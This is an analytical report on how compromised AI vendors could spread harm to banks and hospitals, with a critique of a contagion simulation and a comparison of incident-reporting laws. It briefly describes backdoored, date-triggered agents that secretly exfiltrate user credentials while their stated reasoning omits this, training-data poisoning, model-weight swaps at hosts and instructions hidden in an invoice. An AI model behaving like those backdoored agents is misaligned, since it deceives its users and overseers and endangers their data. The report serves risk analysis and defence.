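Second, compromised vendors impair the banks they serve. Impairment is a number from 0 (normal) to 1 (completely impaired). Each day, a compromised vendor raises a bank's impairment by a random amount between 0.10 and 0.35, with probability

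$$h=6\times\frac{s}{A}\times(0.5+d)$$

Here $A$ is the bank's assets, $s$ is its exposure to the vendor and $d$ measures its dependence on AI from 0 to 1. The paper describes $s$ as a share of the bank's AI-driven work, but the formula divides it by assets, so $s$ is presumably a sum of money. For a bank with $100 billion of assets, $2 billion of exposure and average dependence on AI, $h$ is about 12% a day.

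Third, impaired banks pass losses to other banks. Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.4, every bank with money at stake there takes a loss. Bank $j$'s total loss is

$$\Delta_j=\sum_i 0.55\,w_{ij}\,x_i$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the money bank $j$ has at stake with bank $i$, and $x_i$ is bank $i$'s impairment, or 1 if it has defaulted. The sum covers only banks that have defaulted or reached 0.4. Bank $j$ defaults if the loss exceeds 94% of its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

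Suppose a bank has $8 billion of capital and $2 billion at stake with each of ten other banks. If all ten have an impairment of 0.5, the bank loses $5.5 billion and survives. If the impairment is 0.7, it loses $7.7 billion and defaults, even if none of the ten has missed a payment.

### Results

Leytes ran the simulation 150 times, starting from vendors of high, middling and low importance.

| First vendor compromised | Vendors compromised at peak | Banks impaired at peak | Defaults | Mean loss | Loss exceeded in 5% of runs |
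|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion | $3,104 billion |
| Middle tier | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion | $612 billion |
| Low tier | 6 | 12 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The mean loss when a top vendor is compromised is about eight times that for a middling one, although the top vendors score only about three times as high for importance. Leytes attributes the difference to the giant banks, which are more likely to be a top vendor's clients and which pass on larger losses. When two top vendors were compromised at the start, the peak rose to 187 banks and the mean loss to $3,021 billion.

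The paper gives average assets and capital for each group of banks, which imply roughly $6.4 trillion of capital in total. A loss of $1,612 billion would be about a quarter of that, but the paper gives no formula for the total loss, so it is unclear whether the two figures measure the same thing.

Leytes also found that doubling the time vendors took to patch their systems raised the peak from 128 to 152 banks and the mean loss from $1,612 billion to $2,342 billion. Leytes describes both effects as convex, meaning each extra day of delay does more harm than the one before, and argues that regulators should set firm limits on patching times.

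Those figures support faster patching but fit poorly with the claim about convexity. Doubling the delay raised the number of impaired banks by only 19%. A convex curve through 128 and 152 banks would mean that about 104 banks are impaired even when vendors patch almost instantly, which is hard to believe. Leytes ran only eight simulations for each delay in the test behind the claim, so chance may explain some of the mismatch.

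### The early-warning score

The paper also presents a score meant to help regulators identify which vendors would do the most damage if compromised. The score combines two standard machine-learning models and adds a small bonus for vendors with many client banks. Its inputs include a vendor's past incidents, importance, patching time and number of client banks.

The score has an AUROC of 0.82, which means it would rank a randomly chosen vendor labelled dangerous above a randomly chosen one labelled safe 82% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. A random forest, a common off-the-shelf method, reached 0.805, but a difference that small means little in a system of 60 vendors.

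The labels are a bigger problem. No real compromises were available to learn from, so Leytes generated the labels at random, with a probability $p$ given by

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-2.6+3.4\,(\text{severity})+0.045\,(\text{importance})+0.021\,(\text{patching time})$$

The score takes all three quantities as inputs, so the test largely measures how well it recovers a formula that Leytes wrote. Ranking vendors by the damage they did in the contagion simulation achieved only 0.786, which would be surprisingly low if the labels reflected that damage. Leytes acknowledges that simulated labels inflate the results.

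### Compromises that jump between vendors

The large losses depend heavily on the assumption that a compromise can jump from one vendor to another because they share a customer. Leytes measures the spread with the basic reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for the number of people one patient infects when everybody else is susceptible:

$$R_0=\frac{\alpha k}{\gamma}=\frac{0.10\times 41}{0.18}\approx 22.8$$

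Here $\gamma$ is the daily chance of recovery and $k$ is the average number of other vendors that share a bank with a given vendor. An outbreak grows if $R_0$ is above 1. To bring $R_0$ below 1, the daily chance of a jump would have to fall from 10% to less than 0.44%. The paper gives no evidence for 10%, or for any other value.

The 41 may also be a mistake. Dividing 2,476 links by 60 vendors gives 41.3, but that is the average number of banks per vendor, not $k$. The true $k$ could be as high as 59, which would make $R_0$ about 33.

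Either value is hard to reconcile with the results for minor vendors. The largest vendor serves 88% of the banks, so nearly every other vendor must share a bank with it. Under the published rule, one compromised minor vendor would have about a 38% chance of infecting the largest vendor directly before recovering, and ten would have a 99% chance. The result should then look much like an attack that started at the largest vendor. Yet when Leytes compromised ten minor vendors at once, the attack peaked at only about 27 banks and the mean loss was essentially zero. The code may use a narrower rule than the paper states.

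In the top-tier runs, 43 of the 60 vendors were compromised at the peak, so the average bank would have had about eight of its 11 AI vendors corrupted at once. If the compromise had stayed at the first vendor, up to 194 banks could still have received bad outputs, but each would have had only one corrupted vendor. Leytes does not report a run with $\alpha$ set to zero, which would be easy to add because the whole set of experiments takes about two minutes on a laptop.

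The real incidents of 2026 give some support for jumps between vendors, but by a route other than shared customers. Dragos found signs of one attacker inside two AI hosts at once, and Cursor says that a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to Cursor's own records. Stolen credentials and shared software can connect vendors with no customers in common, and vendors that serve the same bank may have no technical connection. Leytes concedes that real movement between vendors depends on shared code and login systems as well as shared customers.

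### From a wrong answer to a bank's loss

Leytes considers attacks that take a vendor offline, steal data or corrupt a model. The simulation treats all three identically, but an outage ends when the service returns, whereas a bank that approved bad loans based on a corrupted model's output still has those loans after the vendor repairs the model.

The simulation also leaves out the direct cost of bad decisions. A bank can default only because of losses passed on by other banks, not because its own fraud or credit model failed. The reported losses appear to leave out these costs too, since the mean loss in the low-tier result was zero even though 12 banks were impaired.

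The simulation also counts losses at other banks from an impairment that might not affect them. When a bank has an impairment of 0.4, its partners lose 22% of the money they have at stake with it. But a bank whose fraud model misses twice as many frauds as usual can normally still repay what it owes.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes a more plausible route, in which common weaknesses in widely used models cause many firms to misjudge the same risks. A simple estimate of what this would cost one bank is

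$$L=V\times T\times a\times e\times \ell$$

$V$ is the value of the decisions the model handles each day, $T$ is the number of days until someone discovers the problem, and $a$ is the share of the model's answers the bank acts on without correcting them. The error size $e$ is the extra share of those decisions that go wrong, and $\ell$ is the fraction of a decision's value lost when it goes wrong.

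Suppose a model helps a bank decide on $50 million of loans a day. Someone alters the model, and nobody notices for 180 days. The bank follows half of the model's recommendations unchecked, an extra 2% of those loans default, and the bank loses half the money on each, for a total loss of $45 million. If this happened at 128 banks, they would lose about $5.8 billion, roughly 1/280 of Leytes's mean loss for a top vendor.

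These inputs are invented too, and some attacks could be much worse. A criminal group that knew a backdoor's trigger could submit hundreds of applications designed to be approved. But even if $e$ were ten times as large, the loss would be about $58 billion, less than 4% of Leytes's figure. The loss would reach trillions only if the corrupted decisions set off something else, such as a panic.

The time to discovery is probably the hardest of these inputs to estimate. In Leytes's simulation, every compromised vendor has an 18% chance of recovering each day from the first day, whether or not anyone has noticed the compromise, so recovery takes about five and a half days on average. The Prime Intellect swap lasted a little over two days, but one of Anthropic's accidental faults lasted 30 days before the first fix.

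A model of the whole banking system would also need to know whether the errors push banks in the same direction. Suppose the error at each of $n$ banks has a typical size of $\sigma$ and could go either way, so that some banks lend too much and others too little. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two banks' errors, the typical size of the combined error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\rho}$$

If each bank's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the total error across 100 banks has a standard deviation of $10\sigma$ when the errors are unrelated, because most of them cancel out. With a correlation of 0.1 it rises to $33\sigma$, and if all the banks make the same mistake it is $100\sigma$. For example, a shared model that underestimates the risk of lending to property developers could leave many banks with too many of the same bad loans, so that they all take losses in the same downturn.

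Discovering the compromise can itself cause damage. Once 100 banks learn that their credit model was corrupt, they have to stop using it, and depositors may doubt their accounts. Leytes tested a simple version of a bank run, in which each customer of a seriously impaired bank had a 0.5% chance per day of withdrawing their money. These withdrawals raised the loss that was exceeded in 5% of simulation runs by about 18%. However, the simulated customers responded only to a bank's level of impairment, not to news of a compromise.

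### Other estimates and real events

For comparison, *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial risk model to estimate losses from conventional cyberattacks at the 100 largest American banks and 100 other large financial firms. It found that a catastrophic attack on a shared supplier could cost up to about 60 times as much as routine incidents.

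For banks, a one-in-100-year loss from routine incidents was 0.41% of annual revenue. If that is the right baseline, a loss 60 times as large would be about a quarter of a year's revenue. That would be painful, but most large banks should survive it. Business interruption caused most of the losses, so these estimates are of little use for judging losses from corrupted outputs. Chang and colleagues left out losses that spread from one institution to another, while the losses Leytes reports seem to come almost entirely from such spread.

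In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) studied a real attack that forced a bank technology supplier offline for several days. The supplier's customers had trouble sending payments, but backup plans at the banks and the supplier reduced the effect by more than half. Banks that did not use the supplier received fewer payments than usual and ran short of cash, so they borrowed or drew on their reserves. In an earlier version of the study, *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability*, Kotidis and Schreft (2022) noted that these banks then risked being unable to send their own payments.

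This confirms that trouble at a supplier can reach banks that don't use it. But those banks mostly had to wait for their money, whereas in Leytes's simulation such banks lose part of it. A bank can borrow to cover a delay much more easily than it can borrow to replace lost capital.

Delays can still be serious. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, estimated that an attack on one of the five most active American banks would impair 31% of the main payments network on average. If other banks responded by holding on to their cash, missed payments could exceed two and a half times daily GDP. Missed payments are not losses, so this estimate is not comparable with Leytes's figures in the trillions.

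### What regulators have rehearsed

The closest official exercise to a corrupted model seems to be the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes an imaginary attacker who, with help from an insider, redirected payments by changing the recipients' details at two firms at once. Participation was voluntary, and firms worked through their responses on paper.

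The exercise assumed that the firms had already discovered the attack, so it did not test whether they would have noticed it. It showed that recovery depends heavily on clean data, which firms could get from payment systems or other reliable sources. It also supported the view that rushing to restore payments by the end of the day can do more harm than missing the deadline.

Recovering from a corrupted credit model would be harder for a bank. A clean copy of its data would show what an account number was before an attacker changed it, but wouldn't contain the correct version of a credit score that was wrong from the moment the model produced it. The bank would have to rerun every affected application on a trusted model, assuming it had kept the applications, and then decide what to do about loans it had already made.

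More recent exercises focus on disruption. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes a 2026 test based on trouble at a cloud company and other suppliers, with findings due in summer 2027. In its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Bank warned that AI was making the financial system more interconnected through shared technologies and suppliers. The 2027 test will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The published description mentions operational disruption and restoring services, but not a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers.

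### Reasons to doubt a banking crisis

Stefan Kerbl, an economist at Austria's central bank, is sceptical of several common fears about AI and banks. He reviewed reports by five financial institutions, including the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank, in *Good AI, bad for banks?*, a 2025 workshop paper for the European Systemic Risk Board. The institutions' most frequent worries were opaque models, herding (many investors making the same trades), cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers.

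On suppliers, Kerbl replies that many companies develop AI models and that the number is growing. If a few suppliers came to dominate and raised their prices, bank customers would be worse off, but the banking system would not necessarily be less stable. This is a reasonable answer to worries about price, but it doesn't address corrupted outputs, because a compromised supplier can keep its prices low and its service running. A wide choice of models would help a bank replace its supplier after discovering the problem, but wouldn't help the bank discover it.

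Kerbl's argument about herding is more relevant. Banks have different investments and different appetites for risk, so the same AI tool may give them different advice. Trades also affect prices, so if a corrupted model told 50 banks to sell the same bond, the first sales would lower its price and make further sales less attractive. Kerbl adds that financial firms shared data sources and automated trading methods long before modern AI.

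These points make a market crash caused by a corrupted model less likely, but they apply less to lending and fraud. An altered model could approve the same kind of bad borrower at every bank, even if the banks held different investments, and no market price would move quickly enough for them to notice the problem.

As for opacity, Kerbl suggests that models are easier to understand when they write out their reasoning. That may help with unintentional errors, but a compromised model's explanation may omit the harmful action. For example, the date-triggered agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built sent away users' credentials without mentioning it.

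Kerbl's main remedy is for banks to hold enough capital and cash to absorb a shock, whatever its cause. In the loan example, the average regional bank in Leytes's system would lose less than 0.2% of its capital, so its existing capital would cover the loss. Capital would help less if the bank had to stop lending while it worked out which of the past six months' decisions it could trust.

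## Who must report a corrupted model, to whom and how fast

A bank cannot start working out which decisions to trust until it learns that a model was corrupted, and the vendor will often know first. Suppose an intruder alters a hosted model, and for two days the model gives subtly wrong credit scores to banks and subtly wrong advice to hospitals in the EU, the UK and the United States. The service never goes down and the intruder steals nothing. The vendor then discovers the change and restores the model.

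The main laws differ on who would have to report this, and on whether anybody would.

| Rule | Who must report | Do wrong answers alone count? | Who hears | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The bank | Probably, if they affect a critical service | The national regulator, and customers whose finances suffer | Four hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it |
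| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Only if serious harm follows | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| UK regime for critical third parties | The vendor, if the Treasury has designated it | Probably, if the effect is serious | Regulators and affected financial firms | As soon as practicable |
| US banking regulators' incident rule | The bank and its service provider | Only if they materially degrade the service | The regulator hears from the bank, and the bank from the provider | 36 hours for the bank, as soon as possible for the provider |
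| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Only if altered weights lead to death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Much as in California | A state office | 72 hours |

### What a European bank would have to do

The European Union's DORA has applied to financial institutions since January 2025. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of computer systems and harms either the institution's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. An event can therefore qualify without a theft or an outage.

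Banks must report only major incidents. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a major incident affects a critical service and usually passes at least two of six thresholds. Wrong credit decisions at a supervised bank would probably count as affecting a critical service. The two-day alteration passes one threshold because it lasts more than 24 hours. It would pass another if it affected two or more EU countries, reached the press, or cost the bank more than €100,000. Overtime for staff who recheck decisions counts towards that sum. The list of costs does not clearly include loans that go bad because of a wrong score.

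A successful malicious break-in that may lead to "data losses" is enough by itself, even if no other threshold is met. The term includes unauthorised changes that make data inaccurate. A break-in on the vendor's machines arguably meets this test, but a bank could reply that the rule covers only its own systems and that nobody changed the credit score after the model produced it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. After the first notification, the bank has 72 hours to send a fuller report and then a month to send a final one with the root cause. Weekends don't extend the deadlines for the first notification or the fuller report, but a final report due on a weekend or bank holiday can wait until noon on the next working day. If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must also tell them without undue delay,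 so a family that lost a mortgage because of a corrupted score should hear about it.

The vendor has no such duty under DORA, which covers technology suppliers but excludes them from its definition of "financial entities", the group that must report. The bank's 24 hours begin when it becomes aware of the incident. Nine days passed before Prime Intellect published its advisory. If the vendor waited that long after restoring the model to tell the bank, the bank could report a day later, 12 days after the first wrong score, and still be on time.

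National regulators pass the reports to European authorities, which consider whether other countries are affected. Combining the reports could reveal a pattern that no single bank can see, for instance if 50 banks described odd credit scores and all named the same vendor. However, the first notification must state the incident's origin only "where available".

DORA is no help to the hospital, because it covers only finance.

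### Supervision of critical suppliers

DORA also lets European authorities supervise some suppliers directly. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, announced the first list of these suppliers on 18 November 2025 in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), where ICT means information and communication technology. The authorities drew on registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts.

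The list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but nobody has set a timetable. Companies not on the list can volunteer, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

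A bank therefore buys Claude from a supervised supplier if it uses Amazon Bedrock, but not if it buys directly from Anthropic. A host as small as Prime Intellect seems unlikely to qualify for supervision, since the criteria include a supplier's importance to the whole financial system and how easily its clients could replace it.

Supervisors can demand information, inspect a supplier and make recommendations, and the supplier can face fines in some circumstances. According to PayTechLaw, the team has about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two per company. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) adds that European regulators may have limited control over American cloud companies. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) suggests that supervisors could reach unlisted companies indirectly, by reviewing how the listed ones choose subcontractors. Such a review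 might cover a model developer whose product runs on a listed company's cloud.

These powers matter because incidents often start at suppliers. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The European Central Bank traced about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to outside providers (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*).

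Under the British regime for critical third parties, in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must report a serious incident to the affected financial firms as well as to regulators. DORA does not require this of an ordinary vendor. The British definition of an incident covers serious harm to the integrity of firms' data, so corrupted credit scores would have a good chance of qualifying. But the duty applies only once the Treasury designates a supplier, and in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any. If the vendor is undesignated, British regulators would have to rely on banks, which must report serious problems to them but may not know that the model is corrupted. Also in January 2026, European and British authorities agreed to cooperate on supervising critical suppliers.

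### Duties on AI developers

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a patient with chest pain was sent home because of the altered model's output and died, the developer would have to tell the AI Office, but it probably wouldn't have to if a doctor caught the error. Wrong credit scores might count as a serious incident if they discriminated against a protected group, but otherwise the harm might not be serious enough.

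A voluntary code of practice gives these developers firmer deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. The breach category may be the best one for reporting an alteration that has not yet hurt anyone. However, these duties apply to a model's developer, so they would generally not cover a company that only hosts somebody else's model, as Prime Intellect did.

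The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems, including many that score people's creditworthiness, to report serious incidents. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that the EU has delayed the high-risk rules, so this duty is unlikely to help yet.

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but only if they result in death or bodily injury. The definition also includes a developer losing control of a model with similar results, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model's help in making a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Wrong credit scores do not fit any of these categories, however large the losses. A corrupted system prompt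 would not count as a change to the weights, even if it led to a death.

A California developer that had to report would have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It would report to the authorities, not to its clients.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so the act covers few kinds of incident that California's law does not, though its reporting deadline is shorter. The act would not apply to an event in December 2026.

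In the United States, the rule most likely to get a bank notified is the one federal banking regulators adopted in 2021. It requires a bank's service provider to alert the bank as soon as possible if a security incident has materially disrupted or degraded its service for four hours or more. Two days of wrong scores would meet the four-hour threshold, but the provider would have to accept that wrong scores count as degraded service even if the system is otherwise running normally. A vendor might also dispute that selling access to a general-purpose model makes it a bank service provider.

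### International recommendations

International bodies have paid more attention to suppliers that stop working than to suppliers that give wrong answers. In its 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board warns that dependence on a few AI suppliers exposes banks to "disruptions affecting key service providers". It discusses the accuracy of models' outputs separately, under model risk, citing poor data, models that are hard to explain and fictitious answers. It also notes that banks using the same models might make similar lending decisions. A corrupted shared model would combine dependence on one supplier, inaccurate outputs and similar decisions across banks.

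The Board recommends that authorities fill gaps in their data on AI, check whether existing rules cover the risks, and improve their ability to supervise firms' use of AI. None of these recommendations is specific to corrupted outputs, but regulators could consider that risk when they check existing rules.

The International Monetary Fund's note by Adrian and colleagues goes further on shared suppliers. It recommends that regulators examine how many firms depend on each major AI company, how easily they could switch, and which products have another company's AI embedded in them. It also recommends contingency plans for recovery "in the event of disruption". Such plans usually start when a service fails, so they may not start when a model is corrupted but still running.

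The note recommends prompt notice of material incidents, details of the functions affected, and common definitions across countries. These would help regulators connect reports that name the same AI tool. But the note asks financial firms, not their vendors, to report, so it has the same weakness as DORA.

### What a contract can add

A client can write some of the missing duties into its contract. DORA requires banks to put each side's responsibilities and a full description of the service in writing (Springlex, *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, 2022). For important functions, the contract must also cover notice of problems and the bank's right to inspect the supplier.

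If a contract's incident clause refers only to a "data breach", the vendor may not have to report an altered model. A better clause would require the vendor to give notice within, say, 24 hours of confirming any unauthorised change to the weights, system prompt or serving code, even if no data was leaked. A reseller or router would need the same clause with its own suppliers, or the warning might not reach its clients.

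If the vendor also announces every legitimate update, a client that detects an unannounced change has much better reason to suspect an intruder. Staying on one model version keeps a client's saved test replies valid for longer, but it doesn't prevent an attack, since an intruder can put different weights behind the same version name. It may also leave the client with faults that the vendor has corrected in newer versions.

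Audit rights are harder to use. A vendor with thousands of clients is unlikely to let each of them examine its servers, so clients may have to share one auditor. The auditor should check the running model as well as the vendor's written procedures, for example by testing randomly chosen requests with one of the cryptographic methods. A large bank may be able to negotiate such an audit, but a small hospital will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

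### Deleting requests and finding the wrong answers

Contracts also determine which records vendors keep. Hospitals and banks want vendors to delete their requests quickly, because stored prompts can contain medical histories and account details. The theft of customers' stored prompts from Together AI shows that this worry is justified. But if a vendor has deleted all the requests and answers, it can't tell a client which answers to recheck.

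The vendor can avoid much of this conflict by recording the time of each request, the client, the machine that answered, and a hash of the weights that machine had loaded, but not the text. Suppose the intruder altered one of 200 copies of the model, and a hospital group sent 2,000 questions about chest pain on each of the two days. With this record, the group would need to recheck about 20 answers instead of all 4,000.

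The hospital can do that only if it has kept the questions and replies itself. Clients are usually better placed than vendors to keep these records, because they already hold the patient's or customer's file. Their logs should also include the endpoint and model version, since a client that used a router might otherwise not know which company's model produced a reply.

The vendor could also keep a hash of each request and reply, which would let both sides check later whether something between them had changed the text. A plain hash would reveal a short answer such as "91", because anyone could hash all 100 likely scores and find the match. The vendor can prevent this by adding a random number before hashing and giving that number only to the client.

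How long a client needs to keep records depends on how long corruption might go unnoticed. A 30-day log would be plenty for the two-day event, but if the alteration lasted 180 days, it would cover only the last sixth of the affected decisions. A client might therefore keep records of loans and diagnoses for years but delete routine chatbot conversations after a few weeks.

### Whether to make the duties stricter

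The best argument for stricter reporting duties is that the vendor has the information while its clients suffer most of the harm. A vendor that admits to a corrupted model may lose customers or face lawsuits, so it has reasons to wait until it is certain. Adrian and colleagues similarly argue that private incentives for cybersecurity in general can fall short of what society needs. This argument does not depend on simulated losses in the trillions, which are a poor reason for new rules.

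Fast reporting matters even after the vendor has restored the model, because clients can still reverse some decisions. A bank may be able to stop a loan it has approved but not yet paid out, and a hospital can call a patient back. After another nine days, it might be too late to do either.

The reporting burden is a fair objection. Read literally, DORA's thresholds might make even the antique-barometer backdoor a major incident at each of 100 banks, because it would last more than 24 hours and affect several countries. If each bank filed three reports, regulators could receive 300 about a handful of bad loans. DORA may already solve part of this problem, because it lets banks outsource their reporting and the rules on content provide for a combined notification covering several institutions. A vendor could therefore file one set of reports for many clients, though small hosts would still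 need staff who could do this at short notice.

A duty to report every suspected attack would produce mostly false alarms, because most failed tests have innocent causes, and the few real attacks would be hard to pick out. Starting the duty when the vendor confirms an unauthorised alteration would avoid most of these false alarms, although a vendor could delay reporting by being slow to confirm.

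Early reports can also be wrong. Fireworks AI's first statement, for example, was wrong about how much customer data the intruder had reached. DORA sensibly requires little information at first and more later. The same approach would suit vendors, whose first notice could give only the model's name and the known times.

Disclosure can also help attackers. If NEAR AI had published the details of the SGLang flaw before other hosts could fix it, more intruders might have used it. Revealing a backdoor's trigger would be worse, because anyone could then use it at a bank that had not yet switched models. Private notices reduce this danger but may not stay private for long. For example, a developer publicly posted OpenRouter's email about the Prime Intellect swap. The first notice should therefore leave out how the intruder got in and what the trigger was. A bank can stop relying on the model without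 knowing either.

A narrow duty for vendors to tell affected clients within a day or so of confirming an alteration seems worthwhile on balance. Vendors would need to do little beyond keeping the records they need anyway, and the deadlines for banks' own reports would start running much sooner. The main weakness is that a vendor that doesn't look for alterations will have none to report, so the duty would work best if vendors also had to test the running model regularly.

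## How a compromise at the vendor differs from an attack on one institution

Most of these reporting rules start with a report from the bank. That makes sense if the attacker broke into the bank, because its staff can examine the machines, read the logs and restore a clean copy of the model. If the attacker broke into the vendor, the bank can stop using the model but has to rely on the vendor for the rest.

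### The cases compared

The first row of the table is a hypothetical attack on one bank. The other rows are incidents and experiments at vendors.

| Case | Access needed | Reach | What clients could see | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an invoice sent to one bank | None, beyond sending the invoice | One bank | The invoice and the odd answer | Until the bank removes the invoice | The bank |
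| Model swap at Prime Intellect, 2026 | Administrative control of the serving machines | Clients whose requests reached the altered deployment | Missing refusals | 53 hours | Not disclosed |
| Prompt theft that Moore reported at three hosts, 2026 | At the largest, a position where requests arrive | Each host's clients | Nothing in the replies | Months, in the earliest case | Dragos |
| Grok prompt edit, May 2025 | A way around xAI's review of prompt edits | Users of the bot on X | Bizarre replies | Hours | Users and a journalist |
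| Claude misrouting, 2025 | None, because it was an accident | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% at worst | Somewhat worse answers | 30 days to the first fix | Users, then engineers |
| Eclypsium's hardware demonstration, 2026 | Control of a privileged component in the server | One machine at a time | Only the wrong answer | Until the machine reloads the model | Not applicable |
| Poisoned training documents, 2025 experiment | About 250 documents that the vendor collects | Every client of the model | Nothing until the trigger appears | Until the vendor retrains or replaces the model | Not applicable |

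The invoice requires no break-in, so attacks of that kind will probably remain far more common. But the fraudster has to start again with every bank, and each bank has its own software and checks. An intruder at a vendor faces a harder first step but can then reach more clients with almost no extra effort.

The real break-ins have had limited reach so far, partly because they happened at smaller companies. Miller estimates that the three providers OpenRouter removed together handled 0.5% or less of its roughly 25 trillion daily tokens, though this estimate relies on an unofficial identification of the providers. That share could still be as much as 125 billion tokens a day.

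The bank with the bad invoice could trace the cause and repair its own system. Clients noticed symptoms in the Grok and Claude cases, but no client is known to have traced the cause of any alteration in the table, and none could have repaired the vendor's system.

The two kinds of attack can overlap. According to 何, Eclypsium warned that governments could use its hardware method against particular users of a model, so an intruder might enter through the vendor to reach a single target. Theft at a vendor can also lead to attacks on its clients. A German blog post, *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), reports that the thieves who took Dragos's planted keys used them to search for more secrets and tried to create user accounts. If those keys had belonged to a real bank, the breach at the AI host could have spread to the bank.

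### Fifty separate risks or one shared risk

Imagine 50 banks that each run their own model, with a 1% chance per year that an attacker compromises it. If the attacks are unrelated, the chance that at least one bank suffers a compromise in a given year is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{50}\approx 0.395$$

Suppose instead that all 50 banks use one vendor, which also has a 1% chance of compromise a year, and that a compromise there affects every client. The average number of affected banks is still 0.5 a year, but in any given year either none are affected or all 50 are.

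| | 50 separate models, 1% risk each | One vendor, 1% risk | One vendor, 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks affected per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 39.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that five or more are affected | About 0.015% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 50 are affected | Effectively zero | 1% | 0.1% |

An individual bank would see no difference between the first two columns, because its own risk is 1% in both, but the difference would matter a great deal to a regulator responsible for all 50.

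A large vendor can employ far more security staff than a small bank, so its risk may well be lower. In the last column, that risk is 0.1%, which makes every bank ten times safer than it would be alone. All 50 would still fail together about once in 1,000 years, whereas 50 separate banks would practically never all fail at once.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how the harm grows with the number of banks affected. If 50 affected banks do 50 times as much harm as one, the vendor only has to be safer than a typical bank. The harm might grow faster than that, because customers would have fewer unaffected banks to turn to. If it grew with the square of the number of banks, the vendor's risk would have to be about 34 times lower than a bank's for the two arrangements to have the same expected harm.

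A vendor is also a more valuable target. Even if breaking into the vendor cost 20 times as much as breaking into one bank, an attacker who wanted to reach all 50 banks would spend less than half as much by going through the vendor. A vendor may therefore need much better defences than a bank to keep its risk equally low. Nobody seems to have measured either risk, so the 1% and 0.1% are only illustrations.

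### What 50 banks could find together

Sharing a vendor can make a small alteration easier to detect, because every client holds some of the evidence. Suppose each bank checks 2,000 of the model's decisions, and an alteration raises the error rate from 2.0% to 2.5%. One bank would typically find 50 errors instead of 40. To judge whether that is unusual, the bank can divide the rise by the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the error rate when it checks $n$ decisions:

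$$\frac{0.025-0.020}{\sqrt{0.02\times 0.98/n}}$$

For one bank, $n$ is 2,000 and the rise is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about once in 18 checks, so the bank would probably dismiss it. If only four banks combined their results, the same rise would be 3.2 standard errors. With 50 banks, $n$ is 100,000 and the rise is about 11 standard errors, which chance would essentially never produce.

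Pooling error data across banks works less well if the intruder targets just one of them. The combined error rate would then rise by only 0.01 percentage points, less than a quarter of a standard error, so each bank still needs its own tests.

Banks often judge their performance by comparing themselves with similar banks. If they all use the altered model, every bank's error rate rises to about 2.5% and each one still looks average. Leytes observes that direct competitors often use the same vendor, so the banks most likely to compare themselves with one another may also share the fault.

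The banks could instead compare their pooled error rate with last month's, but a new kind of fraud might have raised the rate at every bank. Comparing them with banks that use a different vendor largely avoids this problem, since the new fraud should affect both groups. If 25 of the 50 banks used another vendor, the gap between the two groups would still be about 5.6 standard errors.

Competing banks have good reasons not to share their results. A rival can learn from error rates how well a bank controls fraud, and the checked cases contain customers' data. Competition law also makes banks cautious about exchanging commercial information. Even banks willing to share might define an error differently or learn of their errors months apart.

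However, the calculation needs only the number of decisions each bank checked and the number of errors it found. A regulator or trade body could collect these numbers without showing any bank another's figures. The vendor could collect them too, but it doesn't know which answers were wrong unless its clients tell it.

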